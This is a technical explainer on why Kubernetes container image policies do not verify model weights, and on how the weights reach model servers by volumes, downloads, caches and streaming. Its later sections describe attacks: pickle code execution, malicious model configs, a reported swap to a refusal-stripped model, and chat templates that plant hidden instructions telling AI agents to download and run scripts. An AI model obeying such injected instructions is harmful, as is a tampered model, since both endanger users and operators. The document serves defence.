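# Why container image policies do not verify model weights, and how the weights can be verified

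## Container images, digests and admission checks

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs across a cluster of machines, called nodes, and restarts or moves the programs when something fails. Each program runs in a container, an isolated process with its own set of files. Many organisations use Kubernetes to serve AI models. The container holds a model server, such as the open-source program vLLM, which loads a trained model and answers requests. The trained model consists of files that hold the learned numbers, plus the configuration and tokenizer files that the server loads with them. A change to any of these files can change the model's answers, so for verification they all count as the model's weights. The weights are large (seventy billion parameters at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes), and operators usually store them separately from the server program and supply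 them from a mounted disk, by a download at start-up or from a copy already on the node.

A cluster administrator can set an image policy, a rule that decides which container images may run according to their registry, their digest, or signatures and other signed statements about them. A good image policy will stop an altered model server, but it does not check weights that arrive separately, so the cluster can run a verified server on unverified weights. The policy misses these weights because of what an image digest covers and when the policy acts.

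### What a digest fixes

An image is the package from which Kubernetes starts a container. The Open Container Initiative (OCI), an industry body, maintains the image format. An image consists of layers, which are archives of files, and a small configuration object that holds the program's arguments and environment. On the node, a program called the container runtime unpacks the layers in order, each over the last, to produce the container's filesystem.

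An image's manifest is a short document that lists the configuration object and every layer, each with its size in bytes and its digest. The sample manifest in the OCI specification lists a configuration object of 7,023 bytes and three layers of 32,654, 16,724 and 73,109 bytes.

A digest is a short value that anyone can compute from a file's bytes. For content $C$, with SHA-256 as the hash function,

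$$\text{digest}(C) = \text{"sha256:"} + \text{hex}(\text{SHA-256}(C))$$

where hex writes the 256-bit result as 64 characters. Any change to $C$ changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files that share one. A client that has the right digest can therefore fetch the content from a server it has no reason to trust, recompute the value and compare. The OCI image specification recommends this check for anything from an untrusted source, and recommends comparing the size first, which costs almost nothing and leaves a forger less room.

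The manifest is a file too, so it has its own digest, which is what people mean by the image's digest. If someone alters one byte of a program in the second layer, that layer's digest changes. The manifest lists the layer's digest, so the manifest's own digest changes too. The image digest, a single value of 64 characters, therefore identifies the exact contents of every file in the image, but it covers nothing outside the image. The manifest does not list files that the container reads from a mounted disk, so their contents can change while the image digest stays the same.

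People usually refer to images by tags, readable labels such as v1.42.0 or latest, which the registry (the server that stores images) maps to digests. Anyone with permission to push to a repository can usually point a tag at a different manifest, by mistake or on purpose. *Understanding References in the Open Container Initiative (OCI) Standard*, from the registry-tool project ORAS, also warns that one tag can lead to different digests over time. A digest can't be reassigned this way because it is computed from the bytes. If an image reference gives both, the node uses only the digest for pulling, according to Kubernetes' *Images*, and the tag remains as a note for human readers.

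### What a signature proves

A digest lets anyone detect a change, but a signature is needed to show who produced the bytes. The usual signing tool is Cosign, part of the Linux Foundation's Sigstore project. Cosign signs a small record containing the image's digest and normally stores the signature beside the image in the registry.

The policy must specify whose signatures to accept. In the simplest arrangement, it contains a public key. In the "keyless" arrangement, the signer proves an identity, such as an email address or a GitHub build workflow, to a certificate authority called Fulcio, which issues a certificate for a temporary key. A public log called Rekor records the signature. The policy then specifies the identity and the login service that confirms it.

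A valid signature proves that the holder of a key, or the person or workflow behind an identity, signed these exact bytes. It does not prove that the bytes are safe. Chainguard's *So you want to check image signatures in Kubernetes…?*, by the engineer who wrote the first version of Sigstore's Kubernetes verifier, says that signatures "don't actually prove anything about the image itself". If an attacker slips malicious code into a project's source before the build, the build pipeline will sign the result and verifiers will accept it.

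Policies can also check attestations, which are signed statements about an image in a form that a policy can read. Kyverno is a policy engine for Kubernetes, and its *Sigstore* documentation gives the example of a code-review attestation that records the source repository, the branch and the reviewers. The accompanying policy admits the image only if the branch is main and a reviewer appears on an approved list. The payments company Block built its own verifier, and its *Kube-Policies BinauthZ* describes a test in which the policy must refuse an image that is signed with the right key but whose metadata names the wrong build system. These checks still depend on the signer recording the truth, and the same limit applies to signatures over model files.

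### One pod from request to running

Kubernetes runs containers in pods. A pod is one or more containers that share a network address and volumes, which are directories from outside the containers' own filesystems. A pod that serves a model goes through roughly these steps.

1. A user, or a controller that manages pods on the user's behalf, sends a description of the pod to the API server, the program through which changes to the cluster pass. The description names an image for each container and lists the volumes to mount. The API server authenticates the sender and checks the sender's permissions.
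2. Admission control begins. This is the step at which the API server accepts, changes or refuses a request before storing it. The API server first calls the mutating webhooks, outside services that may edit the description, for instance to add a logging container.
3. The API server calls the validating webhooks, which receive the edited description and can only accept or refuse it.
4. If nothing has refused the request, the API server stores the pod object.
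5. The scheduler assigns the pod to a node.
6. On that node the kubelet, the Kubernetes agent that runs on every node, mounts the pod's volumes. If the weights sit on a persistent volume, which is storage that outlives the pod, they become readable here.
7. The kubelet runs the init containers, which must finish successfully before the main containers start. For each one it has the container runtime pull the image if the node needs it. Teams often use an init container to download weights.
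8. The kubelet has the runtime pull the main containers' images where necessary and starts the containers. The model server opens the weight files and loads them.

An image policy can act during admission or when a node pulls an image. During admission the scheduler has not yet chosen a node, the kubelet has mounted nothing and no download has begun. All that a webhook receives is a description in text. It can read there that a container will mount a volume called, say, "models" at a certain path, but the files on that volume are out of its reach. A check at pull time happens later and on the right machine. Its trigger, though, is the pull of an image, and a program that opens a file on an ordinary volume causes no pull. (An image volume, whose content the node does pull from a registry, is the exception.)

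### Verification at admission

Kyverno and Sigstore's policy-controller are open-source verifiers that run as admission webhooks and work in much the same way. In an example from Kyverno's documentation, the policy covers every image in one test repository and contains one public key. When a user requests a pod with the image tagged "signed", Kyverno reads the image fields in the pod description, matches the name to the policy's pattern, and looks up the tag's current digest. It then fetches the signature from the registry, checks it against the key, and writes the digest into the pod's image field. The user sees only that the cluster has created the pod. A request for the image tagged "unsigned" fails with the message "signature not found", and a request for an image signed with someone else's key fails with "invalid signature". In both cases the API server stores no pod.

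Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* describes how policy-controller combines policies. An image must satisfy every policy that matches it, but if a policy lists several acceptable signers, a signature from one is enough. By default, the controller refuses an image that no policy matches, but it acts only in namespaces (named partitions of a cluster) that carry an opt-in label, unless the administrator reverses the setting.

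Most pods come from higher-level objects such as Deployments, which instruct a controller to keep a certain number of pods running. Policy-controller checks those objects as well as the pods, so the user sees a refusal immediately. Block checks only pods, reasoning that pods are what run and that code for every kind of parent object is hard to keep current. Chainguard points out that checking only pods makes failures confusing, because the cluster accepts the Deployment but the pods don't appear.

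Only a mutating webhook can write the digest into the pod, but another mutating webhook may run afterwards and add a container whose image the first one never checked. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* therefore recommends a validating webhook for any policy that has to cover the final object. Policy-controller registers both kinds. Chainguard prefers that developers replace tags with digests in their configuration before deployment, and that a dedicated verification step run after all the edits.

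Admission checks are quick because the verifier does not download the image. It fetches a signature and some metadata, and the runtime on the node later recomputes the digest of each layer it pulls. Block gives its webhook ten seconds to verify all the images in a request. Its engineers still had to verify images in parallel and cache the results, because one rollout can produce hundreds of identical checks and hit the registry's rate limits.

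Admission also happens only once per pod. If the administrator withdraws a signing key, pods that are already running keep running. The admission check rejects a pod only when something recreates it, perhaps weeks later during an outage, which is why Chainguard recommends continuously scanning running workloads as well.

### The tag race

Unless the webhook writes the digest it checked back into the pod description, an attacker can swap the image after the check. Suppose a pod requests an image with the tag v2. The webhook looks up v2 in the registry, gets digest A, finds a valid signature on A and accepts the pod. If the webhook leaves the description unchanged, the stored object still refers to v2, and the node looks up the tag again some seconds later. If an attacker has moved the tag to digest B by then, the node pulls B, while the cluster's records show an image that passed the check.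 The attacker needs only permission to push to that repository, not a signing key or access to the cluster.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The time-of-check gap is the interval between verifying something and using it. Chainguard reports that careful audits have found the flaw in real admission controllers, but does not name them.

The gap can last far longer than a few seconds. The pull policy controls when the node contacts the registry. Under Always, the default for the tag latest, the runtime resolves the tag again each time the kubelet launches a container, according to Kubernetes' documentation. A container that crashes and restarts within the same pod does not go through admission again, so if the pod stores a tag, the image behind it can be replaced for as long as the pod exists. Under IfNotPresent, the default for other tags, a node that already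 has a copy under that tag skips the pull and may run an older image than the one the webhook checked.

Once the stored object contains digest A, the node requests A regardless of the tag. If the registry returns other bytes, the digest that the runtime computes will not match and the pull fails. Kyverno writes the digest back by default, though an administrator can turn this off, and policy-controller resolves tags to digests for the same reason. Block caches each verification result for an hour under the text of the image reference. The result remains true of the bytes if that text contains a digest, but with only a tag, the cache would lengthen the gap between the check and the pull by up to an hour.

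A file path has the same weakness as a tag, because the bytes it refers to can change between one read and the next.

### Verification on the node

Alternatively, the machine that pulls the image can check it. CRI-O, a container runtime for Kubernetes, reads its image rules from a file called policy.json. The sample file in Kubernetes' June 2023 blog post *Verifying Container Image Signatures Within CRI Runtimes* rejects every image except those from one repository that were signed by the holder of a named email address, confirmed through GitHub's login service.

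The author moves the check onto each node because an admission controller is a single service that verifies images for every node, and the node that pulls an image is generally not the one that ran the check. If an attacker compromises the controller, enforcement fails across the whole cluster. With the rule on each node, an attacker who takes over one machine can rewrite the policy only there. Checking on the node also closes the tag race at the moment of pulling, because the same program resolves the tag, checks the signature on the resulting digest and downloads that digest.

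When a node refuses an image, rather than the admission check, the API server has already accepted and stored the pod, and the scheduler has placed it. The pull fails with the error SignatureValidationFailed, and the kubelet keeps retrying at growing intervals while the pod remains in the cluster without starting.

Every node needs a current copy of the policy file. OpenShift, Red Hat's Kubernetes distribution, automates this, and *About sigstore*, in the documentation for its community edition, OKD, describes how. An administrator creates a ClusterImagePolicy object, and the Machine Config Operator writes its contents into policy.json on all nodes. An ImagePolicy object does the same for one namespace, and the cluster-wide rule takes precedence where the two overlap. Policy-controller also has an object named ClusterImagePolicy, but it has a different format and takes effect at admission,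 so two clusters with a "ClusterImagePolicy" may check images at different points. OpenShift's policies are also slower to change, because the operator suspends scheduling on each node while it applies an update.

Checking images only when they are pulled also leaves a gap, because the kubelet may not request a pull for an image already on the node. In the CRI-O demonstration, after changing the required email address to a wrong one, the author had to delete the local copy of the image before the runtime would refuse it. If a permissive policy in one namespace lets an unsigned image onto a node, a pod from a stricter namespace can then start it without any check. The post's solution was for CRI-O to verify images at container creation as well. In 2023 that required a change to the interface between the kubelet and the runtime. At container creation, the interface passed an image ID or digest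 that the kubelet had already resolved, without the user-written name that the policy's rules match against.

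## How weights reach a model server, and what an image policy sees on each route

Consider an organisation that runs a chat service on its own cluster. The model server is vLLM. The build pipeline signed its image and the pod specification gives the image's digest, so an attacker gains nothing by moving a tag. The model has 70 billion parameters, and its 140 GB of weights fill a few dozen files. Admission control refuses any image without the pipeline's signature. The pod specification, cut down to the lines that matter, looks like this:

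```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: chat-70b
spec:
  containers:
  - name: server
    image: registry.example.com/vllm@sha256:9b1e...47c2  # COVERED: every file in the image
    args: ["/models/chat-70b"]       # not covered: a path
    volumeMounts:
    - name: weights
      mountPath: /models             # not covered: the 140 GB appear here
      readOnly: true
  volumes:
  - name: weights
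    persistentVolumeClaim:
      claimName: model-store         # not covered: the name of a storage claim
```

The digest on the image line covers the vLLM program, the libraries it uses and the default settings in the image's configuration object. If the image is 10 GB, the digest covers one fifteenth of the about 150 GB of files the service depends on. The rest arrives through the model-store claim.

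The digest does not fix the server's arguments either. Arguments and environment variables in a pod specification override the image's defaults. A signed image that loads a vetted model by default will load a different one if the pod's author writes a different path. An admission policy can read that path because the API server receives it in the pod specification, but the path gives only the location of the weights.

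Teams supply the weights in several other ways, and each puts different text in front of the admission check.

### Weights inside the image

The team could copy the weight files into the image at build time. The specification then no longer needs the volume lines, and the image digest covers all 150 GB. A node that pulls the image by that digest cannot receive an altered weight file, so an ordinary image policy does verify the weights on this route.

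The image check covers the weights only if the server reads them from the image. A volume mounted at /models hides the image's files in that directory, and a different path in the server's arguments makes it load weights from elsewhere. Neither change alters the image reference, so the check still passes. An administrator who relies on this route also needs a rule about mounts and arguments.

Dong's *Model Cache Proposal*, a 2024 design document for the model-serving system KServe, lists a custom image as one of three common ways to supply a model. It leaves custom images to separate tools that copy images to nodes in advance. An image volume, which mounts a second image containing only the weights, offers similar coverage if the pod specifies that image by digest.

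### A persistent volume

In the running example, the weights sit on a persistent volume, and several links separate the text model-store from the bytes that vLLM loads. The claim belongs to a namespace, and Kubernetes binds it to one persistent volume. The volume object points to a location in a storage system, such as a directory on a file server. Anyone who can write to that location can change the files without touching the pod, the claim or the volume object.

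A claim name therefore identifies where the weights are stored. If two pods with identical specifications start on Monday and on Friday, they load different weights if the files on the volume change in between, but their admission records are the same. Unlike a digest, the name "model-store" cannot be recomputed from 140 GB of weights.

The storage location matters most when many pods can write to it. Kubernetes's ReadWriteMany access mode lets pods on many nodes read and write the same volume. It suits model storage because every replica of the server needs the same files and some job has to put them there. A Mintlify-hosted guide to NVIDIA's NIM operator, which deploys the company's packaged model servers, uses a ReadWriteMany volume in one example. The guide also lists a read-only option for model storage that is off by default.

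The line "readOnly: true" in the running example stops the vLLM container from writing through its own mount, but it does not restrict other pods that mount the same claim. A search for pods that use model-store also does not find every pod with access, because a pod in another namespace can reach the same files through a claim with a different name. A persistent volume can bind to only one claim, and a claim belongs to a single namespace, so Dong's design shares a model between namespaces by pointing two persistent volumes at the same directory on disk.

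Some systems fill the shared volume as a by-product of serving. NVIDIA's *Model Caching*, part of the documentation for its Dynamo serving software, shows a shared claim mounted at the directory where the library from Hugging Face, which runs the largest public hub for model files, keeps its downloads. NVIDIA's *Helm Model Caching* describes a cache for its Cloud Functions service, in which the first workload downloads a set of files and later workloads can mount the filled cache. If that first download fetched the wrong weights, every later pod that mounts the cache gets them too, even though each pod will have passed the image policy.

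### Download by an init container

KServe is open-source software for serving models on Kubernetes. A user creates an InferenceService, a KServe object whose storageUri field gives the model's location. That can be an Amazon S3, Google or Azure bucket, a web address, a Git repository, a Hugging Face repository, a persistent volume claim or an OCI image. For a bucket or a hub, KServe turns the object into a pod that downloads its own weights:

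1. KServe adds an empty volume to the pod. Kubernetes creates this directory for the pod and deletes it with the pod.
2. KServe adds an init container called storage-initializer and gives it two arguments, the source URI and a destination path, normally /mnt/models.
3. On the node, the storage initializer downloads the files into the shared directory, which it mounts with write access.
4. The initializer exits. The model server starts, mounts the same directory read-only and loads the files.

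This is safer than a volume that many pods can write to, because no other pod can mount the copy once the files have arrived. But it doesn't verify the source or the download.

The pod specification now contains a second image, the initializer's, and an image policy can check its signature. KServe adds the initializer container itself, so the policy has to check the pod after KServe has done so. KServe's default configuration also refers to the initializer by the tag `latest`, according to KServe's *Storage Containers*, so an administrator who requires digests must change the default or have a webhook add the digest. These checks verify the program that fetches the weights but not the weights themselves, because a genuine downloader will deliver whatever the bucket contains.

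KServe's documentation describes no check of the files after the download. The overview of the storage initializer doesn't list one among its features. Neither the version 0.17 documentation for the Python module that downloads the files nor the module's version 0.18.0 description on KServe's package page mentions a checksum or a signature.

Documentation can omit a check that the code performs, and newer releases may differ, since KServe's main Python package had reached version 0.21.0 by June 2026. But the list of settings is stronger evidence than the list of features, because an initializer can compare a download with an expected digest only if someone supplies that digest, and no documented setting lets a user do so.

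Several certificate settings let the initializer confirm that it has reached the right storage server, and they protect the files in transit. They do not check whether the files were changed in storage, so the initializer will still download a file that someone has replaced in the bucket.

A storageUri that points to a bucket has the same weakness as a claim name. An address such as s3://llm/llama-3-70b/ is a prefix, and anyone who can write to the bucket can replace the objects under it. The cloud account controls write access, so the cluster's own logs do not record the change. Each new pod also downloads the weights again. If someone changes the bucket and the team then scales the service from two replicas to four, the two new pods serve different weights from the two old ones, although all four have identical specifications.

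A Hugging Face address in the pod specification can identify the weights if it includes a full commit hash, which depends on the contents of the repository at that commit. KServe's *Deploy InferenceService with model from Hugging Face Hub* gives the format as a repository name followed by an optional hash. The example in KServe's documentation, hf://facebook/opt-125m, omits the hash, but an admission policy could require a full one.

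A model registry adds another lookup. Kubeflow, an open-source machine-learning platform, offers a replacement initializer for addresses such as model-registry://iris/v1. *Model Registry Custom Storage Initializer* describes how the initializer parses the address, looks up the model's location in the registry service, and downloads the model with KServe's ordinary code. In KServe's example, the address leads to a Google storage bucket. The pod specification contains only the registry address, so somebody who edits the registry entry can send every later pod to a different bucket, and a policy that allows only approved buckets cannot check which one is used.

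KServe lets administrators replace the initializer with any program that accepts the source URI and the destination path, so a team can add verification there. However, if two configurations support the same address format, KServe does not guarantee which one it will use. The default covers s3://, gs:// and general web addresses, so a team that installs a verifying initializer for s3:// beside the default cannot be sure that the verifying one runs.

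### Download by the server itself

vLLM can also fetch the model on its own. The team deletes the volume from the running example and changes the argument from a path to a repository name:

```yaml
    args: ["example-org/chat-70b"]
```

When the container starts, vLLM gets the repository through Hugging Face's library and loads the files. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, the library downloads the latest revision unless the caller specifies a branch, a pull request or a full-length commit hash.

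When a maintainer of example-org/chat-70b uploads new weights, the branch main moves to the new commit, and the old commit keeps its hash. A pod that requests main, or requests no revision, gets whichever commit the branch points to at that moment. A pod that requests the full hash gets the old files, or an error if the maintainer has deleted them. Writing "revision: main" in the arguments therefore identifies a place, as a claim name or an image tag does, and doesn't pin a version.

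The pod specification may not contain the repository name. Kubernetes lets an environment variable take its value from a separate object, a ConfigMap or a Secret, and the specification then contains only that object's name and a key. The kubelet looks up the value when it starts the container. Someone who can edit the ConfigMap can change the model without changing the pod specification, and the next container restart uses the new value without another admission check of the pod. An admission webhook would have to fetch the ConfigMap to get the repository name, and the name could change before the container started.

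The library keeps its downloads in a cache directory, whose layout Hugging Face documents. One subdirectory records which commit each branch pointed to. Another stores the files, each named by its hash (SHA-256 for the large ones). A third holds a directory for each commit, with links to the stored files. Anyone can therefore check a file against its name without further information. But overwriting a file doesn't change its name, so a program has to recompute the hash to detect the change.

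A cache in the container's own filesystem disappears with the container, so the next start downloads everything again. Downloading 140 GB takes long enough that many teams move the cache to a volume or to the node, and then they have the problem of stored copies as well as that of moving branches.

### Copies on the node's own disk

Dong's team cut the start-up time of a service running the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 15–20 minutes to about one minute by keeping the model on the node's disk. KServe then added a model cache as an alpha feature in version 0.14 (KServe, *Announcing*, 2024). The cache is off by default.

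To use it, an administrator creates a LocalModelCache object with a source URI, the model's size and the group of nodes that should hold it. KServe runs a download job on each of those nodes, and an agent on each node watches a directory for the files. When they are there, the status for that node changes to ModelDownloaded. An InferenceService gets the cached copy if its storageUri matches the URI in the cache object. The KServe 0.17 documentation does not describe a digest in the cache object, or a signature check when the job finishes or when a pod mounts the copy. Its example URI, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, has no revision.

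The match compares two pieces of text. It relies on an assumption stated in Dong's proposal, that models under a storage URI are "considered immutable", so the controller does not download them again. KServe can prevent edits to the URI field in its own object, but it cannot control the contents of somebody else's bucket. If the publisher replaces the model, nodes that already have a copy keep the old one, while a node that joins the group later downloads the new one under the same name. This helps security because a change at the source does not reach existing copies, but it also hurts security because a withdrawn or altered model stays on the node until someone deletes it.

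In Dong's design, KServe also converts the storageUri into a reference to a persistent volume claim. The user's InferenceService still gives a Hugging Face address, but the pod reads the weights from a directory on the node. A reviewer who looks only at the InferenceService would assume that the pod downloads a fresh copy from the hub.

AWS's *Deploy models from local NVMe storage using kubectl* describes a similar route without a controller for its SageMaker HyperPod service. It gives three ways to load weights from a node's fast local disk. In the simplest, the specification mounts a host path, a directory on whichever node the pod lands on. An administrator has already filled that directory on every node, and the guide includes a one-off pod that copies the files from a bucket to one chosen node. In the other two, an init container checks the local disk and falls back to the bucket if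 the model is missing.

The init container runs a short shell script that lists the model directory. If the directory contains any file, the script reports a hit and skips the download. If the kubelet kills the container partway through the first download, the script treats the partial files as a complete model on the next attempt. vLLM would probably then fail to load the model, which would make the fault visible, but a complete set of altered files would load normally. Dong suggested that the initializer write a marker file when a download finishes, which would detect an interrupted download but not altered files.

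One of the AWS variants copies the weights into memory before the server starts. The user's configuration mounts a volume called model-weights in the server container, but in this variant AWS's operator replaces it with another volume, model-weights-copy. A check of model-weights would therefore examine files that the server does not open.

A host path is even less informative at admission than a claim name, because the same path refers to a different disk on each node and the scheduler picks the node after admission. Two replicas of one Deployment can therefore pass the same check and read different copies of the weights.

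### Mounted buckets and streamed weights

Storage drivers can make a bucket look like a directory. In the running example, the team would keep the same pod specification and have the claim model-store refer to an S3 bucket. When vLLM reads a weight file, the driver turns each read into a request to the bucket. Dong notes that Amazon's driver uses one persistent volume for a whole bucket, so the path in the server's arguments, not the claim name, identifies the model.

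On this route, the server reads the weights from the bucket as it loads them, so the node need not hold a complete copy beforehand. If someone replaces the files during a load, vLLM may read some files from the old model and the rest from the new one. If a program hashes the files before vLLM opens them, vLLM may still read different objects from the ones that were hashed, unless the driver has kept a local copy.

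Streaming the weights also removes the local file. NVIDIA's Dynamo documentation describes ModelStreamer, which sends weights in safetensors format from object storage straight into GPU memory. A companion service, ModelExpress, lets a new worker copy the weights from the memory of a worker that has already loaded them. In either case, a check that reads files from a directory has nothing to examine. With ModelExpress, the new worker depends on whatever the earlier one loaded. The weights in memory may also be laid out differently from the files on disk, in which case the files' digests could not be used to check them.

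### Weights that arrive after start-up

Some servers accept new weights while they are running. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies a model's behaviour, and a team may use dozens of them with one 70-billion-parameter model to serve different customers. vLLM can load an adapter in response to a web request that gives a name and a path or repository, if an environment variable enables this feature. Teams that train models by reinforcement learning use similar interfaces to replace all of a running server's weights after each training step.

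These requests go directly to the server's own network port and bypass the API server, so there is no admission step. No init container runs either, because the pod is already up. At most, an admission policy can detect the environment variable that enables loading and refuse the pod in advance. An adapter loaded this way can change the model's answers as much as a change to the main files, although it is usually a small fraction of their size.

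### Why the webhook cannot hash the files

Several obstacles prevent an admission webhook from verifying the weights, and a faster webhook would remove only one of them. In principle, a webhook can do more than read the pod specification, since image verifiers already fetch signatures from a registry. It might likewise read the 140 GB of weights, hash each file and compare the hashes with a signed list.

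Admission happens before scheduling and before any download, so the webhook cannot yet read weights that will be downloaded or loaded from a node's own disk. The same applies to local persistent volumes. As Dong points out, Kubernetes waits to bind the claim until it has scheduled a pod that uses it, so at admission the claim may not yet be bound to a volume.

A shared network volume or bucket already exists at admission, but its files are not part of the AdmissionReview, the request that Kubernetes sends to a webhook. To read them, the webhook would need its own mounts or storage credentials. Because persistent volume claims belong to namespaces, a central webhook would need separate access to the storage behind every namespace that serves models, which would give it read access to all the organisation's models.

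It would also run out of time. Kubernetes lets an administrator set a webhook's timeout between 1 and 30 seconds, with a default of 10. The data rate that a webhook must sustain to read and hash $W$ bytes in $t$ seconds is

$$r = \frac{W}{t}, \qquad \frac{140\ \text{GB}}{30\ \text{s}} \approx 4.7\ \text{GB/s}, \qquad \frac{140\ \text{GB}}{10\ \text{s}} = 14\ \text{GB/s}$$

In Dong's figures, caching saved roughly 14 to 19 minutes for a model of about 140 GB, which implies an ordinary download speed of about 120 to 170 megabytes per second. At that speed, a webhook with the maximum timeout could read about 3 percent of the weights. Some storage delivers 5 GB per second, so the check might finish in time for a small model or on a very fast file system, but a rollout that creates many pods at once would multiply the load.

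When the webhook times out, its failure policy determines what happens. Under Fail, the default, the API server rejects the pod, so the 70-billion-parameter model would never start. Under Ignore, the API server skips the webhook's check, and the pod starts with unverified weights.

A webhook could start a hashing job and answer before the job finished, but it would then approve the pod without knowing the result. Kubernetes classes such outside work as a side effect and requires something else to reconcile it later, because another webhook may still change or reject the pod. Alternatively, a background service could hash the volumes regularly and the webhook could look up the latest result. That lookup is fast enough, but the result only covers the files as they were at the last scan, and if many pods can write to the volume, the files may have changed since.

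Even an instant hash at admission would leave a time-of-check gap, because the weights could change before the server loads them. The main difference between images and weights on a volume is that the container runtime closes this gap for images by recomputing digests on the node, while nothing on the node does the same for an ordinary volume. A team could write the expected digest of the weights into an annotation, a free-form note on the pod, and a policy could require one on every pod, but the kubelet would mount the volume without checking the weights against the digest.

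Sigstore's developers divided the work the same way when they built an operator that verifies signed models. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* explains that the tools for signing models leave enforcement at deployment to the user, and that the operator fills this gap with a webhook. The webhook adds an init container to the pod without reading the model itself, and that container checks the model files on the node after the kubelet has mounted them. The developers list verification at admission as future work, along with packaging models as OCI artifacts with signed manifests, which a verifier could check without downloading the whole model.

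### Coverage by route

The table applies to clusters that verify the signature and digest of every container image in the pod, including init containers. "Admission" in the middle column means any policy that reads the pod specification.

| Route | What admission can read | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Weights inside the server image | The image digest, which covers the weights | No weight file, as long as the server reads the image's own copy |
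| Persistent volume | A claim name and a path | Every file on the volume, including changes by other pods that can write to it |
| Download by an init container | The downloader's image, the source address and the destination path | The files at the source and the downloaded copy; a full commit hash in the address identifies the intended files |
| Download by the server | A repository name and perhaps a revision, or only a reference to a ConfigMap | The files that the hub returns; without a commit hash, also which version the server gets |
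| Cache or pre-filled disk on the node | A host path or a claim name, with no node chosen yet | The copy on each node, which may differ between nodes |
| Mounted bucket | A claim name and a path | Each object at the moment the server reads it |
| Weights streamed into GPU memory | Server settings and perhaps a source address | The stored weights, or the memory of the worker that supplies them |
| Adapters or weights loaded after start-up | At most a setting that enables loading | Everything that the server loads through its own interface |

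## Who could replace a weight file, and what that would achieve

Unverified weights are a risk if someone can change them or if they can change by accident. In the 70-billion-parameter chat service example, four kinds of actor could make the server load something other than the vetted model: those who control the model's repository on a public hub, those who can write to the bucket or shared volume, those who can write to a node's disk, and those who can edit the deployment. Each needs different permissions, so a check that stops one may not stop another.

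A replacement weight file can run the attacker's code on the machine that loads it. It can also load normally and change the model's answers. The choice of file format can prevent the code from running but not the changed answers, which need a different defence.

### Code that runs when a file loads

Python programs often save objects with a built-in module called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can include calling a function chosen by whoever wrote the file. *Pickle in the Middle*, by Palo Alto Networks' threat-research group Unit 42, explains that the call happens during loading, before the program can check what kind of object it has received. PyTorch, the library behind most language models, has long saved checkpoints (files of trained weights) this way, and many repositories still contain these pickle checkpoints.

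The attacker's code runs with the model server's permissions, so it could read customers' prompts and use any credentials the pod holds. Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI platform, where the code took an access token from the serving container. The researchers could then use that token to read model files from other deployments in the same Google-managed project.

Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files for dangerous instructions, using lists of allowed and forbidden patterns. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), a paper on pickle-based attacks, points out that such lists are inherently incomplete. PyTorch can also load a checkpoint in a restricted mode that rejects most function calls.

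The safetensors format avoids the problem. A safetensors file has a header that gives the name, number format, shape and position of each tensor (a block of weights), followed by the numbers themselves, which the loader copies into memory. The format has no way to specify a function call, so by design a safetensors file cannot execute code, according to the blog Hive Security. An attacker would need a bug in the loader to run code. The server must also refuse other formats. By default, vLLM looks for safetensors files and falls back to pickle-based ones if it finds none, so whoever fills the model directory can choose the format.

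Model repositories also contain configuration files and sometimes Python code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a model that the security company JFrog found on Hugging Face on 24 November 2026. Its configuration file directed the loading library to the attacker's Python files. Anyone who loaded the model with `trust_remote_code`, the setting that allows code from the repository to run, would have run those files before the library read any weights. That day, Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

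Researchers at Zafran Security found three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image and video models, that let a repository run code even with that setting off. According to The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026), the library downloaded a model in two requests and applied the safeguard only to the first. In one variant, the attacker changed the configuration between the requests, which were about 0.3 seconds apart in the tests described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. Hugging Face released a fix on 1 May 2026.

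In a repository that uses safetensors, a check that covers only the large weight files would miss the files most likely to lead to code execution.

### A model that loads normally and answers differently

Prime Intellect, a company that sells access to open models, disclosed on 19 November 2026 that an unauthorised party had replaced the model behind its DeepSeek V4.1 Flash service. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the swap lasted 53 hours and 11 minutes, from 8 to 10 November. The substitute was a publicly available copy of the model, modified to remove its refusals. It refused almost nothing on safety benchmarks, but its scores on two capability benchmarks did not change. The chat template, tokenizer and serving configuration also stayed the same.

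A team that monitored only capability scores and configuration would have missed the swap, but comparing digests of the files the server was loading would have exposed it.

File scanners are little help here. A scanner can search a pickle file for a forbidden function call, but the weights themselves contain no equivalent pattern to search for. Ordinary fine-tuning changes billions of weights too, and no scanner can reliably determine from the numbers whether a change removed the model's refusals or improved its French.

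Testing the model's answers works better when the change is broad, as it was at Prime Intellect, where a set of harmful requests would have revealed it. It works badly when the change is rare. Suppose an altered model misbehaves on a fraction $p$ of prompts, and a team tests it on $n$ prompts that resemble its customers' prompts. The chance that every test passes is

$$(1-p)^n, \qquad \left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.90$$

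At that rate, a run of ten thousand tests would miss the problem nine times out of ten, while a service that answers a million prompts a day would misbehave about ten times a day. If the model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a phrase known to the attacker, tests will almost never find it.

An attacker can achieve the same effect by changing the chat template instead of the weights. The template is a small program, stored with the tokenizer files or inside the model file, that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, found templates that insert a fake system instruction when a trigger phrase appears. The instruction, which is hidden from the user, directs an AI agent to download and run a script. These examples are in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers,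 but models in safetensors format have the same kind of template in a separate file.

### Whoever controls the upstream repository

The upstream actor may be the publisher, someone who has stolen the publisher's account, or someone who has taken over the publisher's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) investigated name takeovers in *Model Namespace Reuse*. When an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name. The new owner can then create a model with the same name as the old one, and programs that request the model by name will download the new owner's files.

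Users may notice if the model was deleted, because downloads fail until someone registers the name. They are less likely to notice if it was transferred, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, and downloads continue to work after the old organisation disappears. If an attacker later registers the old name, the redirect stops and users get the attacker's model instead.

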